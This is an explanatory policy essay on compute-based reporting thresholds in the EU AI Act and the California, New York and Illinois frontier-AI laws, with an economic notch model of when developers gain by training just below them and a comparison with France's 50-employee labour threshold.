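# How AI developers can stay below compute-based reporting thresholds

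## The thresholds and the duties they trigger

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training means feeding the model data and repeatedly adjusting its internal settings. A large model takes so many operations to train that engineers write the total as a power of ten. Above a set total, several laws require the developer to notify a regulator, publish safety documents or report accidents. Below it, the developer has fewer duties, and in some places none. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois chose 10^26, which is ten times as many.

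A developer that wants to avoid those duties can try to stay below the threshold. It can use less compute for training, or it can train as before and arrive at a smaller total, because each law has to define which operations count and every definition has gaps. The incentive to do either depends first on what the laws require above the threshold and which developers they cover.

### What training compute measures

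The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores as an integer scaled by an exponent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 12.345, which becomes 12345 × 10^-3. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. People easily confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The paper compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and by that analogy FLOP per second is the car's speed.

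A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second in total. It would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it would reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples. A developer chooses both before training begins, so it can estimate the total compute beforehand.

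### Why legislators chose it

That foreknowledge is a large part of the appeal of compute thresholds. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, points out that many precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, must be in place during training, so a test that works only on a finished model comes too late for them. Training compute is also a rough guide to capability, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and model performance. A run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim adds that cloud providers can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's model or data, which gives outsiders a way to check compute use.

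Heim also argues that training compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it will usually end up with a weaker model, which poses less risk. By contrast, a developer can lower a model's benchmark score without giving up much real ability. If he is right, regulators have little reason to object when a developer stays below the threshold by using less training compute.

Heim states that his argument holds only for a given architecture and algorithm. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, adds that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both done after the first large training run, can use little compute and still change what a model can do. She writes that compute "can be structured under a threshold". Heim's argument also doesn't cover developers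 who train as much as planned but count less of the compute. A company that can tell in advance that it will cross the threshold can also plan to stay below it.

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and Pistillo and colleagues want to use it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. None of the sources discussed here treats it as a measure of danger.

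### The rules in the United States and the European Union

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first rule of this kind. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. As Heim describes it, companies had to tell the federal government about any such models they were developing or planned to develop, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. When he wrote, in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's legislature had put the same 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and later used it again in the law that succeeded that bill.

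**The EU AI Act** has two layers of duties. The basic layer applies to the provider of any general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that places it on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP in total to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet this test may not count as general-purpose, and some that fail it may.

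The second layer of duties applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute. The Act presumes that these models carry systemic risk, and their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Open-source models otherwise exempt from the documentation duties lose that exemption above the same threshold. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from the moment it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before the model exists.

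The rule creates only a presumption, so a provider above the line can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, such as one at 9 × 10^24, on other criteria listed in an annex to the Act. The American state laws include no such power. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office can act against providers from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

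**California's SB 53** has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If death or serious injury is imminent, they must tell an appropriate authority within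 24 hours. They may not punish safety staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, which under the statute involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also include summaries of their risk assessments in each transparency report and send the state further summaries, normally every three months, on the risks of using their frontier models internally.

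SB 53's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. Descriptions of the law tend to omit this limit; National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) is an example. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still meet the basic duties, but it does not face this penalty for violating them. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

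Much of the commentary on **New York's RAISE Act** describes a version that no longer exists. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of New York and California in *California’s SB 53*. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

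The amendment repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word as California does, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The duties are also similar, but the deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. New York also adds a registration scheme, under which a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the scheme's running costs. Only large developers face penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 for each day that a disclosure is missing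 or false. Accredited New York universities are exempt for academic research. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

**Illinois's SB 315**, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), starts to apply on the same day. Unlike the other two, it requires an annual audit. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the developer, give that auditor access to all reasonably necessary material and publish a redacted copy of the report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, and the framework and the audit from January 2028. The Act sets no later date for transparency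 reports or 72-hour incident reports, so these presumably begin in 2027 too.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above it | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (Heim) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Notify the government, share red-team results | – | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (European Commission) | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Notify within two weeks, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
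| California SB 53 (AGORA) | 10^26 operations | Transparency report, incidents within 15 days; framework if large | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | 10^26 operations | Transparency report, incidents within 72 hours; framework and registration if large | $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly) | 10^26 operations | As in New York, with whistleblower rules; yearly audit if large | $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

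The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, while the three states do not treat it as a frontier model. The laws also differ in what compute they count towards the total, and some critics want the thresholds changed.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which in effect includes every major frontier developer in the world. According to the alert, a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, many companies will soon have to decide for the first time whether to cross the threshold.

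Federal policy has moved to a trigger based on a model's capabilities. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement.

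De Mooy reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. Developers who do not know the score that triggers a review cannot stop just short of it, but they also cannot plan around it for legitimate reasons. De Mooy objects that a company should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. Compute was attractive as a trigger because it let developers know this in advance.

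### Duties on a model and duties on a developer

How much a company gains by keeping its next model small depends on what the duty attaches to. In the EU, the extra duties apply to each model separately. A provider with one model above 10^25 FLOP and another below it owes the systemic-risk duties for the first but only the basic duties for the second, unless the Commission designates the second as a systemic-risk model.

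The state laws combine both kinds of duty. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trained model A with 2 × 10^26 operations and now plans to train model B with 9 × 10^25. Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, B is not a frontier model, so the company does not have to produce a transparency report for B or cover it in its published framework. If something goes wrong with B, the statute encourages the company to report it but does not require this.

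The company itself, though, remains a large frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it sets no end date for that status. So the company has to keep its framework for A, review it every year and keep reporting incidents that involve A. The whistleblower rules are broader because they are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to *foundation* models, with no compute figure. A safety engineer who reports a catastrophic danger from B therefore has the same protection as one who reports a danger from A.

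Illinois copied most of this but changed two things. First, its whistleblower section relies on a definition of catastrophic risk that mentions only frontier models, so a warning about B would, on its face, need another basis, such as a violation of the Act. Second, it defines a frontier developer in the present tense, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. California's wording settles whether a company that crossed the line once and has stayed below it since is still a frontier developer, but the Illinois wording leaves this open to argument, and no court has yet ruled on it. New York kept California's tense but has no whistleblower section.

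In California, the first crossing therefore adds the most duties. A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 avoids all of them by staying below, whereas one that has already crossed avoids only the duties tied to the new model. A company may cross without finishing a training run, because the California and New York definitions also cover a developer who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power. A company that begins a run meant for 2 × 10^26 and abandons it halfway may therefore already be a frontier developer.

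### Avoidance, evasion and two kinds of response

Avoidance is staying below a threshold lawfully. For example, a developer might see that the statute sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and design its next model to use 9 × 10^25. Evasion achieves the same result through a false or missing report. A developer might know that its run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations but tell the regulator it used 9 × 10^25, or it might deploy the model and file nothing.

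Economists who study size thresholds distinguish instead between real responses and reporting responses. In a real response, the activity shrinks. For example, a developer who had planned 1.2 × 10^26 operations might stop training at 9 × 10^25 and accept a somewhat weaker model. In a reporting response, the activity stays the same and only the count changes. A developer might carry out all 1.2 × 10^26 operations but leave out of its total those it spent generating synthetic data (training data written by another model).

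The two distinctions partly overlap. A real response is more or less by definition avoidance, since a developer that used less training compute has nothing to hide. A reporting response can be avoidance or evasion. Leaving out synthetic-data generation, for example, is avoidance if the law does not count it and evasion if the law plainly does. Where the law is unclear, nobody can be certain which it is until a regulator or a court decides.

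A developer would mostly evade the state laws by not filing. If it considers itself below the threshold, it files nothing and gives no one a compute figure to check. Even for developers that do file, SB 53 does not list training compute among the contents of a transparency report, and New York and Illinois do not prescribe it for their disclosure statements, although agencies there can ask for more. The statutes forbid materially false statements, but only by companies that are already frontier developers, and only about catastrophic risk and how the company handles it. The ban therefore does not clearly cover a false compute total.

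## When stopping short of a threshold pays

A developer gains from stopping short of a threshold only if the duties above it cost more than the forgone compute is worth. Economists use the word "notch" for a point where a small increase in size causes a jump in costs. The American state laws create one at 10^26 operations. A run that exceeds that number, even by one operation, produces a frontier model and triggers all the duties at once.

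### The notch model

Let C be the training compute of a planned AI model, V(C) the model's value to the developer, and p the price of one operation, so that the training run costs pC. Without a reporting law, the developer would choose C0, the amount of compute that maximizes V(C) − pC. The law adds a lump-sum cost K once C exceeds the threshold C*. K includes all the costs of compliance work, delay, and whatever rivals learn from the disclosures, and it is the same whether the developer exceeds the threshold by 1% or by 100%.

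If C0 is below C*, the law changes nothing. If C0 is above C*, only two choices are worth considering. A developer that crosses should train with the full C0, since K is the same everywhere above the line. A developer that stays below should go right up to C*, because each extra operation up to C0 is worth more than it costs. (In practice it would leave a margin for miscounting.)

Choosing between C0 and C* requires a formula for value. A convenient one is V = a ln C, where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant for each developer. Every doubling of compute then adds the same value, about 0.69a. This fits Heim's point, drawn from research on scaling, that compute must grow exponentially to produce roughly linear gains in task performance. Using the formula also means assuming that the amount customers pay rises in step with those gains.

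One more operation adds a/C in value and costs p, so the developer's preferred compute is C0 = a/p. Write r for C0/C*, the ratio of preferred compute to the threshold. At C0 the run costs exactly a, which leaves a ln C0 − a. At C* it costs a/r, which leaves a ln C* − a/r. Subtracting the second from the first gives the loss from cutting back:

loss = a(ln r − 1 + 1/r)

The developer stops short when K is larger than this loss.

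The figures below describe hypothetical developers and assume that a run at the threshold costs $100 million. This is close to the $104 million that Clark calculated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* for 10^26 operations at 2024 prices. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed, which gave $69 million, and then added half again for failed runs. Since a equals the cost of the preferred run, it is $120 million for a developer with r = 1.2 and $200 million for one with r = 2.

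| Preferred compute, as a multiple of the threshold (r) | Value given up by stopping at the threshold | Compute cost saved | Net loss | Time for compute to grow by this factor, at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $10.5 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | 3 weeks |
| 1.2 | $21.9 million | $20 million | $1.9 million | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 | $60.8 million | $50 million | $10.8 million | 13 weeks |
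| 2 | $138.6 million | $100 million | $38.6 million | 22 weeks |
| 10 | $2,303 million | $900 million | $1,403 million | 75 weeks |

Small cuts lose a developer little money because the last operations in a well-planned run are worth barely more than they cost. A developer with r = 1.2 that stops at the threshold gives up $21.9 million of value but saves $20 million on compute, for a net loss of $1.9 million. For small cuts, the net loss is roughly the cost of a run at the threshold times half the square of (r − 1), so doubling the overshoot roughly quadruples the loss.

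The notch model also predicts a gap just above the threshold. If K were $10.8 million for every developer, none would train a model using between 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and those who would otherwise have done so would stop at 10^26. Economists call this bunching, and in other fields they have used its size to estimate how costly a threshold is.

### How long a small cut lasts

The last column of the table converts the same cuts into time. If the compute used for the largest AI models grows fivefold a year, it grows by 20% in about six weeks. A developer that stops at 10^26 instead of its preferred 1.2 × 10^26 therefore releases a model about six weeks behind the one it could have released.

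The same growth soon makes stopping short expensive. Suppose the developer's preferred compute also rises fivefold in the following year, while the threshold and the cost of a run at the threshold stay the same. Its r rises from 1.2 to 6, and the loss from stopping at 10^26 rises from $1.9 million the first time to $575 million the second. Unless K is enormous, the developer crosses the threshold with its next model, and the first cut has delayed the crossing by about a year.

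Heim doubts that cutting compute to avoid regulation is practical. He argues that developers are already under great pressure to economise on compute, and that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last to be a meaningful advance. In the illustration, a developer with r = 10 would lose $1.4 billion by stopping at the threshold. His argument is convincing for a company just below the threshold that plans a full generational jump, but weaker for one whose next jump would end a little above the threshold or one that releases intermediate models between generations.

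*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that cheaper computing steadily lowers the cost of reaching any fixed threshold. For an established developer whose a stays the same, a lower p raises C0 and makes stopping at C* more costly. But lower prices also bring smaller companies to the threshold for the first time. If a run at 10^26 costs $50 million instead of $100 million, a newcomer with r = 1.2 loses only about $0.9 million by stopping, and the same K is twice as large relative to that loss.

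### What compliance costs

O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish the administrative costs of regulation, such as preparing reports, from the substantive costs of changing a product to meet a standard. The state laws impose mostly administrative costs, while the EU Act adds substantive ones, such as the cost of securing a model against attack.

The best official figure for the burden of a purely administrative duty comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies planning a run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a very large computing cluster, to notify the department each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across all respondents and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Rinehart (2025), in *How much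 might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 each. At $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage in a California cost study he also discusses, that is about $33,500 a year per company.

Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a company that sells crypto-payment tools to shops suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, though her business does not train frontier models. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they estimated 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours from a similar exercise for the RAISE Act. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but even 2,810 hours at the lawyers' wage would cost less than $300,000.

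The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the Act's rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation, which differs from the law that passed. For a model at 10^26 FLOP, it allowed about €644,000 for five extra staff to run internal evaluations, €410,000 for external evaluations (assuming the model fails the first one) and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, or about €1.4 million in total. The group describes this as 0.07% of the €2 billion investment in such a model, but most of that investment is in chips and other hardware. For a training run that costs $100 million in rented computing, the share is about 1.4%. The group, which wanted stricter rules, did not estimate the cost of cybersecurity, so the true total could be much higher.

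Each of these estimates can serve as K in the illustration. If K is $33,500, only a developer that wanted to exceed 10^26 by less than 3% would stop short. The limit rises to about 13% if K is $815,500, and to about 17% if K is €1.4 million, treating a euro as a dollar. If each of a developer's models is ten times as large as the last, and their sizes fall at random relative to the threshold, roughly one crossing in fifteen would land within 17% above it. At these estimates, the cost of compliance work alone gives very few developers a reason to stop short.

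Stopping short is more likely to pay at the EU threshold of 10^25. Clark estimated that a run of that size costs $10.4 million, so any given proportional cut loses a developer a tenth of what it would at 10^26. Compliance is hardly cheaper, since The Future Society's cost components for a model at 10^25 still add up to about €980,000. On those figures, a developer that would otherwise use up to about 1.47 × 10^25 would do better to stop at 10^25. The real range is somewhat narrower, because providers must produce technical documentation below the threshold too. More companies may also fall within this range than within the one at 10^26. Clark, who co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a run.

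### Costs that recur and costs that vary

K should include all the later costs of crossing the threshold, so it is larger than a single year's bill. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* stresses that SB 53 sets up continuing oversight, and according to the law firm ZwillGen, even a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model needs its own transparency report. At $300,000 a year, five years of this work would cost $1.5 million before discounting.

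Under the proposed federal rule, one training run above 10^26 operations would have meant two years of reporting to the Commerce Department. After its first notification, a company would have had to write in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. These confirmations would have been short emails, more a nuisance than an expense.

K also depends on which company crosses the threshold. California requires the full framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up's K is probably closer to the administrative estimates than to The Future Society's €1.4 million. A $1 million cost matters least to the companies with the heaviest duties, because they have the most revenue.

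Automation could shrink K further. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the computer-based compliance work, such as testing other AI systems for flaws, compiling reports and watching for incidents, although tasks like guarding a data centre will still need people. They suggest that legislators could write "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. The notch would then be small when the rule took effect.

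### Delay and disclosure in a race

The estimates above cover staff time, fees and paperwork, but not the cost of releasing a model later, which could be much larger when several companies are racing. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the Act's sponsor says the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft believe every second counts in the race to build transformative AI.

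The EU and state laws do not make a developer wait for official approval of each new model, so any delay comes from testing and documentation. The growth figures in the table can be used to compare that delay with a cut in compute. A developer with r = 1.2 falls six weeks behind the frontier if it stops at the threshold, and equally far behind if it crosses and then spends six extra weeks on evaluations before release. If it cares only about its distance from the frontier, it should stop short whenever compliance would delay release by more than six weeks.

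The Future Society assumed that a model trained with 10^26 operations would need slightly more than five months of additional internal evaluation, and counted only salaries as the cost. Delaying release until all of it was finished would set the developer back as much as training on time with half the compute. This is an extreme case because a company can run many evaluations during training or alongside tests it would do anyway. But delaying release by even a few weeks could easily cost more than any compliance bill quoted above.

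Disclosure can also raise K by shortening a leader's advantage. The company that leads the race profits from its lead until rivals catch up, and they may catch up sooner if they learn what is possible or how far ahead it is. For illustration, if a leader earns an extra $30 million a month while it is ahead, and disclosure lets rivals catch up two weeks earlier, the leader loses about $14 million. That is more than the $10.8 million it would lose by cutting its compute from 1.5 × 10^26 to the threshold. A developer in fourth place has no lead to lose, so the same disclosure costs it almost nothing.

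Companies act as if such information matters. Heim notes that researchers disclose the compute used for their models less often than they once did, probably for competitive reasons. Under SB 53, merely publishing a transparency report for a new frontier model reveals that the model used more than 10^26 operations. The risk-assessment summaries that large developers add may also reveal something about what the model can do.

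Legislators have tried to limit what rivals can learn from companies' disclosures. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records laws, partly to protect trade secrets, and the state publishes only anonymised annual summaries. The federal proposal treated companies' answers as confidential. Heim warns that a threshold based on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms, would expose more. A company that published both numbers would reveal how much its algorithms had improved. Under the present laws, which count raw operations, disclosure to rivals probably adds much less to K than it could, though for a company with a valuable lead it may still add more than the paperwork does.

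The RAISE Act's sponsor draws the opposite conclusion from the race. He argues that companies cut corners because their competitors do, so a minimum standard for all of them removes the pressure. This makes sense among companies above the threshold, since each bears a similar cost K and none falls behind the others because of it. But a company that stops at 10^26 avoids that cost while its larger rivals bear it, so it still has an incentive to stop there.

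### Reasons to cross anyway

The logarithmic formula assumes that value rises smoothly with compute, but customers may pay a premium for the best model on the market. In that case, a small cut in compute can cost a developer a lot. Suppose a rival has trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and having the larger model would bring in an extra $50 million. A developer that would otherwise use 1.2 × 10^26 loses about $52 million by stopping at the threshold, instead of $1.9 million. If the rival had used 3 × 10^26, the developer would not earn the premium either way, and the loss would again be $1.9 million. Stopping short therefore suits companies that are not competing to have the best model, or that sell cheaper and more specialised models.

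A developer that already has duties because of an earlier AI model saves less by keeping its next one below the threshold. In the notch model, its K includes only the duties the new AI model would add. Under SB 53, those are mainly a transparency report and an extension of the developer's existing framework.

Under an earlier version of the bill, a company that had already crossed the threshold would not have avoided any transparency reports by keeping its next model below it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July 2025 text, which defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model above 10^26 operations. A large developer would have had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model, whatever its size. The final law requires these reports only for frontier models, which reduces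 reporting on small models but restores a reason to keep a model just under the threshold.

Concern for its reputation could lead a company either to stay below the threshold or to cross it. According to The Future Society, several duties in the EU draft matched what AI companies were already doing, and a company that advertises its safety testing gains little by avoiding a duty to describe it. A large company that released a model at 99% of the threshold could also expect awkward questions from journalists and legislators. But a company above the threshold must report serious incidents that it might have preferred to handle quietly. There are no good figures on these effects, which surely differ between companies.

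In the EU, a model below the threshold may still face the extra duties if it is designated, and the European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. If the probability of designation is q, stopping short saves only (1 − q)K on average. Suppose K is $1 million and a run at 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million. A provider that would prefer 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP loses $0.71 million by stopping at the threshold, so stopping pays if q is zero. If q is 30%, the expected saving falls to $0.70 million and the provider does slightly better to cross.

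A provider that crosses the threshold can also expect to bear less than the full K if it has a good case for contesting the classification. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the duties continue to apply if the Commission rejects the provider's argument. If the provider expects to win with probability s, the gain from stopping short shrinks to about (1 − q − s)K, not counting the cost of making the case. Providers of narrow or unremarkable models are the most likely to win, so contesting the classification may suit them better than giving up compute.

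### When better algorithms do the same job

A developer can also end up below the threshold because a more efficient training method lets it use fewer operations. Suppose it planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and its researchers then find a method that gets a third more out of each one. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations would now produce an equally capable model. If the developer only needed that level of capability, perhaps for a particular product, it loses nothing by staying below the threshold, and it saves a quarter of its compute bill and avoids K.

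Better algorithms eliminate the loss from staying below the threshold only for developers with a fixed target. For a developer that wants the best model it can afford, the loss stays the same. If better algorithms multiply the effect of each operation by e, the value of a run becomes a ln(eC), which equals a ln C + a ln e. The second term is the same at every level of compute, so neither the preferred compute C0 nor the loss from cutting back to C* changes. A developer that stops at 10^26 operations may have a better model than it planned, but it still gives up the improvement that the extra compute would have brought.

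An outsider who sees a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP can't tell which of these things happened. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an analysis of compute thresholds in regulation, notes that leading laboratories have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones, and they have good commercial reasons to do so even where no threshold exists. It is also difficult to estimate how much of a fall in compute came from better methods. Heim's 2024 review of research on algorithmic efficiency found only a few papers, with widely differing estimates. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know C0, the amount of compute the developer would have used without the law, but a developer that stays below the threshold has no duty to reveal it.

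## How firms respond to size thresholds in labour law

In France, many labour-law duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. Nobody can observe how many people a firm with 49 would have hired without those duties, but France has thousands of firms on either side of the threshold. Economists use the firms well away from it to estimate how many there would be close to it if the duties didn't exist. They compare this estimate with the actual number to measure how many firms limit their hiring to stay below the threshold, and to work out what the duties cost firms.

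### The bunching estimator

The method starts with a count of firms at each size. Small firms usually far outnumber large ones, and the count falls smoothly as size increases. A researcher fits a curve to the counts well below and well above the threshold and extends it across the sizes in between. This curve is the counterfactual, an estimate of how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold.

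Let n_j be the actual number of firms with j employees and c_j the number on the curve. If N is the largest size that escapes the duties, and L is the size at which the counts begin to rise above the curve, the excess mass is

B = Σ (n_j − c_j), summed from j = L to j = N

The missing mass above the threshold is

M = Σ (c_j − n_j), summed from j = N + 1 to j = U

where U is the last size before the counts return to the curve. Dividing B by c_N gives the relative excess, b, which makes it possible to compare countries with very different numbers of firms. The figures below are invented, for a threshold at 50 employees.

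| Employees | Firms on the curve | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 210 | 225 | +15 |
| 48 | 205 | 235 | +30 |
| 49 | 200 | 335 | +135 |
| 50–52 | 570 | 480 | −90 |
| 53–55 | 530 | 470 | −60 |
| 56–58 | 490 | 460 | −30 |

Here B is 180 and b is 0.9, so the extra firms amount to nine-tenths of those that would normally have exactly 49 employees. M is also 180, as expected if every extra firm below the line came from just above it. The counts return to the curve after 58, so the largest cut that any firm made was about nine employees. In the notch model, a firm that made this largest cut is indifferent between staying at 49 and crossing the threshold, so the profit it gives up by staying equals the cost of the duties. The researcher can therefore estimate K from that lost profit without measuring the cost of the duties directly.

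The curve implies that 1,590 firms should have between 50 and 58 employees, and the actual number is only 180 lower. Some of the firms that remain in this range may face lower costs than others of similar size, and some may be unable to adjust their staff quickly or may not know the rule.

Saez (2010) pioneered the method in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, a study of incomes where the marginal tax rate rises. Kleven and Waseem (2013) extended it to notches with tax records from Pakistan, and used the people who remain just above a notch to estimate how many cannot or do not adjust. Kleven (2016) explains in *Bunching* that a kink changes the slope of the choices open to a person or firm, while a notch changes their level. According to his review, economists have applied the method well beyond tax, including to education and regulation.

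The estimate assumes that firm counts would follow a smooth curve without the threshold and that no other rule begins at the same size. If another rule does, the researcher measures the combined effect. The estimate also assumes that the threshold does not affect firms far from it, which is doubtful when firms face it year after year. A firm that holds back this year starts next year smaller than it otherwise would, so over time the distortion can spread well beyond sizes near the threshold.

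Even when all of this holds, the estimator uses only recorded size, so a firm with 49 workers looks the same as a firm that has 50 but leaves one out of the count.

### France's 50-employee threshold

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) is the best-known study of the French threshold. It uses the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main estimates come from the 41,067 manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000.

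A French firm that reached 50 employees in those years had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also had to accept a union representative if the workers wanted one, set up a profit-sharing plan, send the government a detailed monthly report on its labour contracts, and formally assess each worker over 45. It faced greater liability for workplace accidents and much higher costs if it dismissed ten or more people at once.

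Garicano and colleagues assumed that the counts follow a power law rather than fitting a general curve to them. In a power law, the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. They estimated β at 1.8, so the number of firms falls by a factor of about 3.5 each time size doubles.

The actual number of firms at each size rises above the line from about 46 employees, with a peak at 49. It drops sharply at 50 and stays low until about 59. Beyond that, it follows a lower line with the same slope. By the study's estimates, the number of firms at each of these larger sizes is about 9% below the line for small firms.

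Most of the study's results depend on that lower line. A fixed cost of crossing, like K in the notch model, would produce a peak and a gap but no lasting drop, because a firm that has paid it has no reason to stay small. A cost that rises with each employee makes every firm above the threshold somewhat smaller. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the size of the drop that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

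They also estimated a fixed cost, which was unexpectedly negative, at minus 94% of one worker's annual wage. They suggest that firms recover some of the expense because the required records help them run the business better. Together, the fixed and per-employee costs come to about 21% of one annual wage at the fiftieth employee, or roughly €6,700, and rise by 2.3% of a wage with each further employee. For a firm with 50 staff, the initial cost is less than half a percent of payroll.

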